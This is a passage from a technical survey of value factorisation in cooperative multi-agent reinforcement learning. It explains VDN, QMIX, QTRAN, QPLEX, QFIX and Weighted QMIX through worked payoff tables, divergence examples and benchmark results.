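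Recursive FMQ is the strongest of these, but it works only for one-shot games.

A different approach is to have agents take turns learning, as in *Multi-Agent Alternate Q-Learning* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). While one agent learns, the others keep their policies fixed, so the learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem with fixed rewards and transitions. The method amounts to swapping two lines of code in independent Q-learning. If each agent comes close enough to its best reply on every turn, the joint policy converges to a Nash equilibrium, which no agent can improve on alone.

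Su and colleagues state limits to the guarantee. The equilibrium may not be the best one. In the 3-by-3 game, if agent 2 plays B during agent 1's turn, agent 1 learns to avoid A, and the team ends up with 0. The proof requires a unique best action in every state, although adding a tiny random amount to the rewards breaks ties. Turns can also be long. With rewards of at most 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerated error of 0.1, the bound requires about 1,200 complete updates of an agent's table per turn. In practice, Su and colleagues use shorter turns and let agents reuse data from earlier ones, so the guarantee no longer holds. The method still consistently beat ordinary independent Q-learning in their experiments, which included simulated robots and StarCraft.

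Taking turns therefore removes non-stationarity, at least within a turn, but not relative overgeneralisation. The effects of factoring on these two problems are best considered separately.

### A factored fit follows the team's behaviour

Wang and colleagues derived a closed form for the best additive fit with one component per agent. It shows that if the agents explore independently of one another, the fit ranks each agent's actions in the same order as independent learning would. The 3/8 threshold therefore applies unchanged to VDN, and the fit still depends on the teammates' behaviour.

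The fitted values show how much moves. Suppose both agents play A with probability p and split the rest evenly between B and C. The best additive fit is then:

| Joint action | True payoff | p = 0.1 | p = 1/3 | p = 3/8 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both play A | 8 | −17.92 | −6.22 | −4.50 | 7.68 |
| One plays A | −12 | −9.12 | −4.89 | −4.50 | −9.12 |
| Neither plays A | 0 | −0.32 | −3.56 | −4.50 | −25.92 |

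The payoffs never change, but the learned value of (A, A) ranges from −17.92 to 7.68 depending on what the agents did while collecting data. The preferred joint action switches at p = 3/8, where all nine fitted values are equal. A factored learner of this kind therefore still has a moving target, which affects the actions it chooses.

With larger components, the fit still changes with the sampling distribution, but less. Write the payoff as Q = Q_in + Q_out, where Q_in contains the Hoeffding effects that fit inside some component and Q_out contains the rest. If the sampling covers every joint action, the components reproduce Q_in exactly, however often each joint action occurs. The overall fit is therefore Q_in plus the best fit to Q_out, and only the fit to Q_out depends on the sampling. It is zero under uniform sampling but usually nonzero otherwise.

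If the components can represent the payoff exactly, the fit no longer depends on the agents' behaviour. This is true of all-pairs components in the firefighting game and of a single pair component in the 3-by-3 game. With one component per agent, however, an exact fit means that the payoff is a sum of single-agent terms. Independent learners already rank their actions correctly in such a game when they explore independently, because a change in the teammates' behaviour raises or lowers all of an agent's values by the same amount. So in a one-shot game, a sum with one component per agent fully removes non-stationarity only where the non-stationarity would not have changed any agent's choice.

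In the six-agent Dispersion game, effects that the factorization omits can reappear as non-stationarity. The payoff is the number of agents who pick the less popular action, and with components for all fifteen pairs the team earned the full payoff of 3 under uniform sampling. Suppose instead that each agent picks the second action only one time in ten. Nearly all the data then come from joint actions where at most three agents pick the second action, and in that range each additional one adds 1 to the payoff. The best pairwise fit extrapolates this trend. It assigns 4.7 to the joint action where all six pick the second action, whose true payoff is 0, and 2.8 to an even split, whose true payoff is 3. A team that acted on this fit would switch to the second action together. If it then collected new data mostly around that joint action, the next fit would lead everyone to switch back to the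 first action. Real learners update gradually and start from different random values, which can break such a cycle.

### What the shared error gains

Under the shared loss, each agent's update accounts for the part of the reward that its teammates' components already predict. Sunehag and colleagues designed VDN with this in mind. In their example, the team reward is a sum, r = r₁(o₁, a₁) + r₂(o₂, a₂), where o is an agent's observation, and each agent sees its own goals but not necessarily its teammate's. An independent agent 1 also receives r₂, which it cannot predict from its own observations. Sunehag and colleagues call this a spurious reward.

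In the Fetch task from "Value-Decomposition Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning", two agents carry items across a small map, and the team scores 3 for each pick-up and 5 for each delivery. When agent 2 delivers an item while agent 1 is walking, an independently trained agent 1 raises its value for walking. Under the shared loss, agent 2's component has already predicted most of the 5, so the remaining error is small and agent 1's value hardly changes. The trained components behaved this way, with agent 2's rising sharply just before its own delivery and agent 1's staying fairly flat. Across seven tasks with ten runs each, agents trained with value decomposition did much better than independent learners or a single learner controlling both agents.

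This doesn't contradict the equal rankings derived above, because Wang and colleagues assume that each agent can work out the full state from its own observation, while the agents in Fetch see only a small window. Wang and colleagues also prove that without this assumption, or without independent exploration, a general formula for the fit is unlikely to exist, because it would solve a broad class of least-squares problems with no known formula.

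Even with full observation, the shared loss gives steadier targets in longer tasks. Suppose two agents reach a state where each can earn 1 by picking the right one of three actions. A factored learner correctly values the state at 2. An independent learner whose partner still explores uniformly values it at 1⅓, and this estimate rises gradually to 2 as the partner improves. The estimates for all earlier states whose values depend on this one change with it.

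Wang and colleagues interpret their formula as a form of credit assignment, or working out how much each agent contributed. They call the term it subtracts, (n − 1)/n times the overall average return, a counterfactual baseline. Difference-reward methods subtract the full average instead. If every joint action has a reward of 1, a difference reward gives each agent 0, while the additive fit gives each agent 1/n, so the shares add up to the reward. Q-learning requires this because it also uses the sum to estimate the values of later states.

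The credit VDN assigns doesn't always prevent "lazy agents", which learn to contribute little to the task. One still appeared in the single-corridor version of Fetch when the agents didn't share network weights.

### Fitted values that diverge

In tasks with many steps, a moving fit can cause worse problems than ranking actions wrongly. Wang and colleagues give an example with two agents, two actions and two states, where both agents always see the state. The first state gives no reward, and the team can never leave it. In the second state, the reward is 1 if both agents play action 1 and 0 otherwise. The team stays there unless both agents play action 2, which moves it to the first state. The best policy from the second state is for both agents to play action 1 forever, for a discounted return of 1/(1 − γ).

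Suppose the data are uniform and the learner repeatedly fits a sum with one component per agent to its current targets. Let V be its current value for the second state, and let the first state's value be 0. The targets for the four joint actions are 1 + γV, γV, γV and 0. The best additive fit then gives the best joint action a new value of

V′ = (5γ/4) V + 3/4

If γ is above 4/5, V grows without limit. At γ = 0.9, the correct value is 10. Starting from 0, the estimate passes 10 after nine rounds and reaches 57 after twenty and about 780,000 after a hundred.

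The value is inflated because three of the four targets contain γV and the fourth doesn't. An additive fit to these targets gives 1.25γV instead of γV in the corner opposite the fourth. That corner is also the maximum, which the next round uses as its target. The agents still choose correctly in this example, but the inflated value would mislead them if they had to choose between this state and another.

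Wang and colleagues show that training on data from the team's current policy helps prevent divergence. If both agents follow an ε-greedy rule and prefer action 1, the growth factor becomes γ(1 + ε²/4). At γ = 0.99, the values diverge only if ε is above about 0.2. At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, they settle at 10.2, close to the correct 10. They prove more generally that if the best policy is unique and ε is small enough, the procedure has at least one stable set of values that leads to the best policy, and values that start close enough to it stay close.

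The theorem does not guarantee that training will get there. In the 3-by-3 game, the same procedure has a stable solution at (A, A), where the reward is 8, and others at joint actions with reward 0. Starting with uniform exploration leads to one of the zero-reward solutions. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies similar stable points, which also occur in richer methods.

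The other way to remove the non-stationarity is to use a richer class of functions. Wang and colleagues prove that if the learner can use every joint value function that satisfies IGM, it converges to the correct values from any data that cover all joint actions. Such a class can match every target exactly, which leaves no error that depends on how often each joint action is sampled. But the class must then be able to give each joint action its own value, so the proof doesn't show that the learner needs fewer parameters than a joint table.

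### Old data

Deep Q-learning stores past experience in a replay memory and trains on random samples from it, so some of its data is out of date. An old sample is still correct for a joint learner, because it includes the joint action that produced the reward. An independent learner's samples leave out the teammates' actions, so an old reward may reflect policies the teammates no longer follow. A factored learner also stores the joint action, so each sample is correct, but the samples contain joint actions in outdated proportions. Those proportions affect the best fit whenever the sum of local components can't match the joint Q-function exactly.

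Old data also break the equivalence between factored and independent learning, sometimes in favour of factoring. Suppose agent 1's action X lowers the team's reward by 1, agent 2's action Y raises it by 5, and the two effects add. Each agent chose its action 10% of the time early in training and 90% of the time later, and the replay memory holds equal amounts of data from both periods. The agents explored independently within each period, but X and Y tend to occur together over the whole memory. An independent agent 1 therefore sees an average reward of 3.1 with X and 0.9 without it, and learns to prefer X even though it lowers the team's reward. The factored learner fits the data exactly and finds that X lowers the reward by 1.

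Foerster and colleagues proposed two corrections for independent learners. The first weights each old sample by how likely the teammates are to choose the same actions now, relative to when the agent stored it. This is mathematically sound if every agent sees the state, but as exploration fades, most weights become tiny and only a few samples count. The second adds a "fingerprint" to each observation, consisting of the training episode and exploration rate at the time, so the network can tell old samples from recent ones.

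They tested both fingerprints and weights on StarCraft battles of three against three and five against five. Plain replay still beat no replay, despite its stale data. Fingerprints greatly improved non-recurrent networks, while the weights helped only slightly. Recurrent networks gained less from either, partly because they can often infer the stage of training from how randomly their allies behave. *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes another option, sampling every agent's experience from the same period.

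In the closest test for factored learners, Wang and colleagues trained VDN on nine StarCraft II maps, saved all its experience, and then trained new teams on these fixed records. VDN, which can represent only sums of local values, did poorly on the data that an earlier VDN had produced. QTRAN and QPLEX, which can represent far more joint value functions, did well. Training from fixed records causes other difficulties too, such as unreliable values for actions that rarely occur in the data, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the additive form, although all three methods trained on the same data.

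## Monotonic mixing and agreement between individual and joint best actions

When a factored Q-function has one component per agent, each agent can maximise its own component without variable elimination or max-plus. Since 2018, several methods have continued to learn one utility per agent and have each agent act on its own utility alone, but they combine the utilities into the joint value with a richer function than a sum. This works only if the agents' individually best actions together maximise the joint value.

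### Individual-global-max

Son and colleagues named this agreement individual-global-max, or IGM, in 2019. Baisero, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write it with sets, because several actions can tie for the highest value:

argmax Q_1(a_1) × … × argmax Q_n(a_n) = argmax Q(a)

Each argmax on the left is the set of one agent's best actions, and × forms every joint action that takes one member from each set. So the best joint actions must be exactly the combinations of individually best actions. In a task with many steps, Q_i depends on agent i's own history and Q depends on the joint history h. The equation must then hold for every h, which can be impossible because of private information or ties.

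With IGM, each agent can find its part of the best joint action by comparing only its own m actions, so a team of n agents examines n·m values instead of mⁿ. For 20 agents with three actions each, that is 60 values instead of about 3.5 billion. The agents also don't need to communicate when they act. This suits centralised training with decentralised execution, in which the learner uses all agents' information during training but each agent later acts on its own.

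A plain sum satisfies IGM, because switching an agent from a worse action to a best one raises that agent's term and changes no other.

IGM only requires each agent's utility to be highest for its action in the best joint action. In the 3-by-3 game, the reward is 8 if both agents choose A, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. Giving each agent a utility of 1 for A and 0 for B and C satisfies IGM for the true rewards, even though these utilities are useless as predictions of reward. But a team has to learn its utilities by fitting a joint value built from them, and no sum of utilities can fit these rewards.

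### Monotonic mixing in QMIX

Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, replaced the sum with a mixing network, a small neural network that takes the agents' utilities as inputs and outputs the joint value. Its main constraint is monotonicity:

∂Q / ∂Q_i ≥ 0 for every agent i

Raising one agent's utility therefore never lowers the joint value. If the agents switch one at a time from any joint action to their individually best actions, each switch raises one input of the mixing network or leaves it unchanged, so the joint value never falls. Together, the individually best actions are thus at least as good as any other joint action.

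This argument proves only half of the set equation, that individually best actions together form a jointly best action. The converse can fail because a slope may be zero. If the mixing network's output does not depend on agent 2's utility, any action by agent 2 can be part of a jointly best action, even if another action has higher utility for agent 2. If all the slopes are positive, the two sets are equal.

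The mixing network is monotonic because its weights are never negative and its activation function is increasing. Small networks called hypernetworks compute the weights from the true state of the environment and take absolute values to keep them non-negative. They also compute the biases, which can have any sign. The state enters through the weights because feeding it directly into the mixing network would force the joint value to be monotonic in the state too. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) uses the smoother ELU activation because the usual ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs, which could cut off the learning signal to every agent at once. After training, the team can discard the mixing network and the hypernetworks, since the agents need only their utilities.

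For a small example, suppose two agents choose A or B, and the team gets 0 if neither plays B, 1 if one does and 8 if both do. The best additive fit to uniform data is off by 1.5 in every cell. Now give each agent a utility of 0 for A and 1 for B, let x be the sum of the two utilities, and mix them as

Q = x + 6 · max(0, x − 1)

The result is 0, 1 or 8, as required, and the weights 1 and 6 are both non-negative.

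### Which payoffs a monotonic mixture can represent

A monotonic mixture can represent a payoff if each agent's ranking of its actions doesn't depend on what the others do. Each agent's utilities can then be the ranks of its actions, and the payoff never falls when a rank rises. With enough hidden units, the mixing network can approximate any such increasing function of the ranks. If some agent strictly prefers X to Y for one choice of its teammates' actions and Y to X for another, no utilities can represent the payoff, because the mixing network would have to increase with that agent's utility in one case and decrease with it in the other.

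A sum requires an agent's gain from switching actions to be the same whatever its partner does, while a monotonic mixture requires only that the gain not be positive for some of the partner's actions and negative for others.

The 3-by-3 game fails even this weaker test because switching from B to A gains 20 if the partner plays A but loses 12 if the partner plays B.

The six-agent games that Castellini and colleagues used all fail it too. In Dispersion and Sparse Dispersion, an agent should join whichever side is smaller. In Platonia it should send the telegram only if nobody else does, and in Aloha it should broadcast only if its neighbours are silent. In the Climb and Penalty Games, agents need to match their teammates. Firefighting also fails, but only when a firefighter stands between two burning houses that each have another firefighter beside them.

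Among payoff tables with random entries and no ties, one in three two-by-two games passes the test. Only one in 240 three-by-three games does, because all three rows must rank their entries in the same order, and so must all three columns.

A payoff that fails the test may still have a good monotonic approximation. Rashid and colleagues describe a two-by-two game that pays 2 for (A, A), 8 for (B, B) and 1 otherwise. Its best monotonic fit to uniform data gives 1.33 for the three poorer joint actions and the correct value of 8 for (B, B). They also generated random games for two to four agents with two to four actions each, in which the best joint action pays 10 and the others pay less. Few of the larger games can be monotonic, yet QMIX's estimate of the highest payoff was much closer to 10 than VDN's.

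The 3-by-3 game is harder. Son and colleagues trained QMIX on it for 20,000 steps of uniform exploration, and the table sets their result beside the best fits:

| Joint action | Payoff | Best additive fit | QMIX as trained | Best monotonic fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both play A | 8 | −6.22 | −8.08 | 8 |
| One plays A | −12 | −4.89 | −8.08 | −6 |
| Neither plays A | 0 | −3.56 | 0.01 to 0.03 | −6 |
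| Mean squared error | | 50.6 | 35.6 | 32 |

The least-squares monotonic fit ranks A first for both agents. To do so, it has to raise the value of joint actions in which only one agent chooses A to the level of the safe joint actions, so it gives both kinds −6, the average of −12 and 0. The trained network instead ranked A last for both agents, which forces the value of (A, A) down to the level of the joint actions with only one A. Monotonic mixing can therefore pick out the best joint action of this game, but QMIX's training did not reach the fit that does.

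### The two-step game of 2018

The original QMIX paper used a two-step game to show the limits of VDN. In the first step, agent 1 alone chooses which of two games the team plays next. In the safe game, every joint action pays 7. The other game, from the mixing example, pays 0, 1 or 8. With a discount factor of 0.99, the safe game is worth 6.93 at the start and the other is worth 7.92 under optimal play. Rashid and colleagues trained each method with fully random exploration, so that only the form of its Q-function could limit what it learned.

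| Method | Value of choosing the safe game | Value of choosing the other game | Learned payoff of (B, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 6.93 | 7.92 | 8 |
| Independent agent 1 | 6.96 | 4.47 | 4.50 |
| VDN | 6.94 | 6.35 | 6.51 |
| Sum with state-dependent weights | 6.98 | 6.37 | 6.58 |
| QMIX without the state | 6.94 | 7.93 | 8.02 |
| QMIX | 6.93 | 7.92 | 8.00 |

VDN ranks the joint actions of the second game correctly but values (B, B) at 6.51, so it chooses the other game, where the reward is 7, and misses the 8. Kang and colleagues later built their test of pairwise sums in the same way. The independent agent 1 values B at 4.5, because it averages over a partner who plays B half the time. Non-linear mixing corrects VDN's error, but weighting its sum by the state does not, because the values within one state are still additive.

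The game favors QMIX because its second stage is monotonic. In StarCraft II battles, the non-linear mixing wasn't always necessary on maps where all units were of one type, but on maps with several unit types, QMIX needed both the state and the non-linear mixing to do well.

### QTRAN

Son and colleagues removed the monotonicity constraint from the joint value. Their method, QTRAN, trains a separate network for the joint Q-function without tying it to the agents' utilities, then adjusts the utilities until the same joint action maximizes both their sum and the joint Q-function.

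The method is easiest to state with advantages. An agent's advantage u_i(a_i) is its utility for an action minus its highest utility, so it is zero for a best action and negative for the rest. The joint advantage U(a) is the joint value of a joint action minus the highest joint value. QTRAN's condition is then

U(a) ≤ u_1(a_1) + … + u_n(a_n)

with equality where every agent plays its best action. The right side is never positive and reaches zero only at individually best actions. A joint action in which some agent plays a worse action therefore has a negative joint advantage and cannot be a best one. In other words, the sum of utilities, after a constant shift, is an upper bound on the joint value that touches it at the chosen joint action. The bound can be very loose elsewhere.

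In the paper, a third network, the state-value network, learns the shift, and three losses train the system:

- One loss fits the joint network to the usual Q-learning target.
- Another penalises any gap between the shifted sum and the joint value at the individually best actions.
- The last penalises the shifted sum for falling below the joint value at any other joint action in the data.

For the last two, training holds the joint network's values fixed. The target uses the agents' individually best actions, so the method never has to search the joint actions.

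In the 3-by-3 game, the joint network reproduced the payoffs to within 0.02. Agent 1 learned utilities of 3.84 for A, −2.06 for B and −2.25 for C, and agent 2 learned 4.16, 2.29 and 2.29. Their sum at (A, A) is 8.00, and every other sum lies above the payoff, so both agents play A and the team receives 8. But the sum for (A, B) is 6.13, although its payoff is −12. Son and colleagues found that such loose bounds can make training unstable, because a bad joint action can look almost as good as the best one. Their second version, QTRAN-alt, therefore requires that, whatever the teammates do, at least one of an agent's actions makes the sum equal the joint value.

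The QTRAN paper tests both versions of its method, QTRAN-base and QTRAN-alt, on a hunt in which two or four predators earn a reward of 1 for a joint catch and pay a penalty when one tries alone. With four predators and the larger penalties, those trained with VDN and QMIX learned to run away from the prey. At the largest penalty, 1.5, QTRAN-alt kept improving over ten million steps, while QTRAN-base never earned a positive score.

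The losses only push the utilities towards the condition, so IGM holds approximately at best. The joint network also sums features from the agents' own networks, which reduces the data it needs but limits the functions it can represent. Rashid and colleagues found that QTRAN barely beat independent Q-learning in relatively easy StarCraft II battles, and attributed this to the difficulty of optimising its losses.

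Son and colleagues also argued that their condition is necessary for IGM, up to a rescaling of the utilities. Baisero and colleagues object that this argument shows only that some rescaling meets the condition, not that all utilities satisfying IGM do. In the 3-by-3 game, if each agent has a utility of 10 for A and 0 for B and C, IGM holds. But at (B, B) the individual advantages sum to −20 while the joint advantage is −8, which violates the condition. Rescaling the utilities to 4 for A and 0 for B and C satisfies it. QTRAN's losses can therefore penalise utilities that already lead to the best joint action.

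### QPLEX

*QPLEX* (2020) builds IGM into the network instead of encouraging it through losses. It splits each agent's utility into its highest value and its advantage, as above, and builds the joint value from the two parts separately. The part for the highest values can have any form that doesn't depend on the actions. In the other part, each agent's advantage has a positive weight λ_i(h, a):

U(a) = Σ_i λ_i(h, a) · u_i(a_i)

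Positive weights can't change the sign of an advantage, so the joint advantage is zero when every agent plays a best action and negative otherwise, which is what IGM requires. Because λ_i depends on the whole joint action, the weights can make the joint advantage of each suboptimal joint action any negative number. QPLEX can therefore, in principle, represent every joint Q-function that satisfies IGM. Its name comes from "duplex dueling", because it splits Q-values into value and advantage both for each agent and for the team.

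Baisero and colleagues quote the formula λ_i = U(a) / (n · u_i(a_i)) for the required weight of each agent with a negative advantage. These weights give the wrong joint advantage when only some agents deviate from their best actions. If one agent deviates from A in the 3-by-3 game, the weights give −10 instead of −20. Dividing by the number of agents that deviate, rather than by n, gives the right value.

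They also raise two problems with the theory in *QPLEX*. First, the conditions on advantages that the paper uses to define IGM allow every individual advantage to be zero while the joint advantage is negative, which violates IGM. For example, if both agents value A, B and C equally in the 3-by-3 game, all the stated conditions hold, yet the agents may play any of the nine joint actions and only one is best. The correct condition is that the joint advantage is zero exactly when all the individual advantages are. The QPLEX network satisfies this, so the error affects only the definition. Second, the paper's claim to represent the whole IGM class relies on an approximation theorem for continuous functions, but the required weights can be discontinuous. A weaker theorem covers such weights and excludes only degenerate functions that no real task is likely to produce.

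### The weighted form

QPLEX also multiplies each agent's advantage by an additional positive weight that does not depend on the actions, which adds nothing to what the λ_i can already do. Baisero and colleagues reduce the whole class to a single weight:

Q(h, a) = w(h, a) · f(u_1, …, u_n) + b(h)

Here w is any positive function and b is any function of the joint history. The function f is never positive, and it equals zero only when every individual advantage is zero. The simplest choice of f is the sum of the advantages.

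This form satisfies IGM. When every agent plays a best action, f is zero and the joint value is b(h). Otherwise f is negative and w is positive, so the joint value is below b(h). The form can also represent any joint Q-function that satisfies IGM, with b(h) equal to that function's maximum over joint actions at h and w equal to the joint advantage divided by f wherever f is not zero.

The 3-by-3 game takes a few lines. Give each agent an advantage of 0 for A and −1 for B and C, let f be the sum of the two, and set b = 8:

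| Joint action | f | w | w · f + 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both play A | 0 | any positive number | 8 |
| One agent leaves A | −1 | 20 | −12 |
| Both leave A | −2 | 4 | 0 |

The fit is exact. If w were fixed at 1, the form would be a sum, and the joint advantage would be −1 after one agent leaves A and −2 after two. The true joint advantages are −20 and −8, which the form matches with weights of 20 and 4. When f is the sum of the individual advantages, QTRAN's condition amounts to w ≥ 1, which both weights satisfy. Multiplying the individual advantages by 10 divides the weights by 10, to 2 and 0.4, and the second violates the condition.

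The same construction can represent every payoff with a unique best joint action. Each agent gets an advantage of 0 for its part of that joint action and −1 for any other action. If k agents deviate, f is −k, and w is the shortfall from the best payoff divided by k. In the six-agent Climb Game, the best joint action is for everyone to play A, which pays 6. If one to five agents deviate, the payoff is 0 and w is 6/k. If all six deviate, the payoff is 3 and w is ½. In a one-shot game, requiring IGM therefore rules out almost no payoffs, since payoffs drawn at random practically never tie for best.

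In the Climb Game, this generality takes 729 values, as many as the joint table has, because w needs one for each of the 728 joint actions other than the best and b is one more. A neural network can represent w with far fewer parameters, but it then has to estimate the weights for joint actions that rarely or never appeared in training, which is the same problem the joint learner has. Components for every pair of agents need far less data, but maximising their sum takes a great deal of computation in a large team. The weighted form is trivial to maximise, but learning its exponentially many values depends on the network's ability to generalise.

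### QFIX in practice

Baisero and colleagues turn the formula into a family of methods called QFIX, which take an existing method such as VDN or QMIX, compute its joint advantage, and pass it through w and b. For VDN, f is the sum of the agents' advantages. The version that they test, Q+FIX, keeps the original joint value and adds a correction:

Q₊(h, a) = Q_base(h, a) + w(h, a) · U_base(h, a) + b(h), with w > −1

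If w and b are zero, this is the original method, so the network only has to learn corrections to it. For the 3-by-3 game, with VDN as the base and the utilities used above, b is 8. The value of w is 19 when exactly one agent chooses an action other than A, and 3 when both do.

Training treats U_base in the correction as a constant, and this matters a good deal. The error then reaches the utilities only through the original joint value. *QPLEX* does the same. Otherwise, the learning signal that distinguishes an agent's actions would be multiplied by w + 1, which in the 3-by-3 game is 20 for one joint action and 4 for another. Baisero and colleagues suspect that such uneven signals harm training, but they say nobody fully understands why treating U_base as a constant helps.

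Their main tests use SMACv2, a set of small StarCraft II battles in which unit types vary randomly between battles. They ran each method five times in nine scenarios, with teams of 5, 10 and 20 from each of the game's three races. VDN was not competitive, and QMIX often learned quickly at first but settled at a lower level. QPLEX did very well in four scenarios, fell behind in three and was unstable in two. With Q+FIX, VDN and QMIX performed about as well as QPLEX or slightly better, and learned more steadily. Only the version built on VDN was more likely than not to beat each of the other methods by a statistically significant margin.

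The gains came with small mixing networks. These are the parameter counts for the Protoss race:

| Method | 5 against 5 | 10 against 10 | 20 against 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 38,000 | 83,000 | 201,000 |
| QPLEX | 135,000 | 326,000 | 882,000 |
| Q+FIX on VDN | 20,000 | 50,000 | 138,000 |
| Q+FIX on QMIX | 54,000 | 180,000 | 743,000 |

Q+FIX always adds parameters to the method it corrects, so Baisero and colleagues also trained a larger QMIX, with 166,000 mixing parameters, and a smaller Q+FIX on QMIX, with 29,000, in the smallest Protoss battles. The larger QMIX did no better than the ordinary one, and the smaller Q+FIX did about as well as the full version, so size doesn't explain Q+FIX's advantage.

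It is less clear whether the larger class of functions explains this. In these experiments, QPLEX and Q+FIX computed their weights from the state and the joint action, without the agents' histories, as the standard QPLEX code does. In this form, QPLEX can't represent every function that satisfies IGM, and Baisero and colleagues could not prove that QFIX can. The ranking of methods also depends on the measure. At the end of training, QPLEX was above QMIX and VDN in average return, which the methods train to maximise, but below both in the share of battles won. The Q+FIX versions did best overall on both measures.

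Overcooked, the other benchmark, has two agents preparing meals in a shared kitchen, and both see everything. A Q+FIX version performed best in all five layouts, with 20 runs in each, and its lead over independent Q-learning, VDN and QMIX was statistically significant in four. The version built on QMIX did best in the harder layouts, even though plain QMIX sometimes did worse than VDN. The comparison did not include QPLEX. Baisero and colleagues suggest that VDN did well because agents can finish the meals while working fairly independently. The results are therefore little evidence about games like the 3-by-3 table, where the team is penalized if only one agent chooses A.

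## Why training can settle on the wrong joint action

Monotonic mixing can rank A first for both agents in the 3-by-3 game, but QMIX finished training with A ranked last. Training reduces the error on the joint actions the agents sample, and the fit with the smallest error may rank the wrong joint action first. The agents then act on that fit and collect more data around that joint action.

### Weighted QMIX

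A variant of the game shows the problem even when every joint action counts equally:

| Agent 1 ↓ / Agent 2 → | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **B** | −12 | 3 | 0 |
| **C** | −12 | 0 | 5 |

The best monotonic fit that ranks A first for both agents gives (A, A) its true value of 8 and the other eight joint actions −5 each, with a mean squared error of 45.6. The best monotonic fit overall ranks A last. It gives −8 to the five joint actions that contain an A, 5 to (C, C) and 1 to the remaining three, with an error of 36.2. A team that acts on this least-squares fit therefore plays (C, C) and earns 5 instead of 8.

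Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted QMIX*, blame the equal weighting of joint actions. If the team cares only about choosing well, the value of the best joint action matters more than the others. They therefore multiply each squared error by a weight w(a):

Σ_a w(a) · [Q(a) − Q̂(a)]²

Weighted QMIX proposes two rules for weighting each joint action's error in the fit. Central weighting gives a weight of 1 to the best joint action and a smaller weight α to all others. Optimistic weighting gives 1 to every joint action that the fit currently undervalues, since any of these might be the best, and α to the rest.

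With central weighting, the totals for the variant game are:

| α | Best fit with A first | Best fit with A last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 410 | 326 |
| 0.5 | 205 | 270 |
| 0.1 | 41 | 115 |

When A is ranked first, the fit is exact at (A, A), so all its error lies on joint actions with the small weight and shrinks in proportion to α. When A is ranked last, the fitted value of (A, A) cannot exceed those of the joint actions that pay −12, and part of the resulting error keeps its full weight. At α = 0.5 and α = 0.1, no other ranking gives a lower weighted error than ranking A first. The other eight fitted values are still all −5, so the weights improve the choice of joint action but not the accuracy of those eight values.

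Rashid and colleagues instead illustrate the failure of equal weights with the original 3-by-3 game, reporting a fit that values (A, A) at −12. That fit has an error of 44.4, while the monotonic fit that ranks A first has an error of 32. Exact least squares therefore selects the right joint action in the original game but the wrong one in the variant.

They prove that for any payoffs with a single best joint action, a small enough α makes the best weighted fit rank that action first. In a one-shot game, the proof works for any α below

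Δ² / (R² · mⁿ)

where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best payoffs, R is the range of the payoffs and mⁿ is the number of joint actions. For the variant game the bound is 0.0025, although 0.5 is already small enough. For the six-agent Climb Game it is about 0.0003, and by direct calculation the true threshold under central weighting is about 0.07. The more joint actions there are to outvote the best one, the smaller α has to be.

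Giving a sample a small weight α is much like throwing it away. On the StarCraft II maps, performance dropped considerably when α was too low, and Rashid and colleagues settled on α = 0.75 for central weighting and 0.5 for optimistic weighting. Both values are far above those the proof covers.

The practical algorithm also trains a second, unrestricted network for the joint value and uses it to compute the learning targets. Since nobody knows the best joint action in advance, central weighting gives full weight to the team's current greedy joint action, in which each agent takes its highest-utility action, and to any joint action whose target is higher than the second network's value for that greedy joint action.

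In the hunt with eight agents and a penalty of 2 for catching alone, both versions solved the task faster than QTRAN, while QMIX and QPLEX failed. QMIX with only the weights or only the second network also failed. In StarCraft, the weights helped most when the agents explored for longer than usual. But on the *corridor* map, QMIX with long exploration was the only method to win any battles until Rashid and colleagues changed the design of the second network.

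### Fits that reproduce themselves

The practical weights depend on what the team currently prefers, which makes training circular. A 2026 analysis of stable points describes the loop in general terms:

1. The current greedy joint action fixes some part of the loss that training does not adjust directly, such as the weights or the sampling probabilities.
2. Training fits the values under that loss.
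3. The fitted values give a new greedy joint action.

If the new greedy joint action is the same as the old one, training stops there, and that joint action is a stable point, though not necessarily a good one. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2022) had already diagrammed such transitions in *Greedy-based Value Representation for Optimal Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. In their diagram, an action that leads back to itself is a possible end of training.

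Ordinary QMIX has such a loop because exploration depends on the greedy action. In the original 3-by-3 game, suppose each agent plays its greedy action 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the three at random. The mean squared errors of the best monotonic fits, weighted by how often each joint action occurs, are:

| Current greedy joint action | Best fit with A first | Best fit with A last |
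|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | 0.62 | 43.7 |
| (B, B) | 8.7 | 0.44 |

When the agents explore around (B, B), both play A about once in 900 plays, so an error of 20 on (A, A) adds little to the fitting loss. To rank A first, the fit would have to raise its estimate for a lone A from −12 to the level of the safe joint actions. A lone A occurs in 6% of plays, so this would add more to the loss. The refit therefore keeps A last, and the team continues to earn 0. Around (A, A), the same comparison of losses keeps A first. An ideal monotonic learner leaves (B, B) only if the exploration rate ε is above about 0.95.

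The hunt works in the same way. The analysis simplifies it to two agents with six actions each, including "capture", and a reward of 10 for a joint catch. By the calculation above, not capturing is stable only while ε is below about 0.29 with a penalty of 2, or about 0.91 with a penalty of 5. This fits the experiments with eight agents. With a penalty of 2, QMIX failed when ε fell from 1 to 0.05 over 50,000 steps, but it learned to capture when ε fell over a million steps or stayed at 1. With a penalty of 5, it failed in both of those cases.

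Changing how agents explore is therefore another way to address the problem, because sampling a joint action more often has the same effect on the loss as giving it more weight. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) change the ε-greedy rule to correct the undervaluing of optimal actions. Jo, Lee and Han (2026), in *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, learn several sub-value functions so that the team keeps trying alternative high-value actions when the best one shifts during training.

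### Stable points in richer methods

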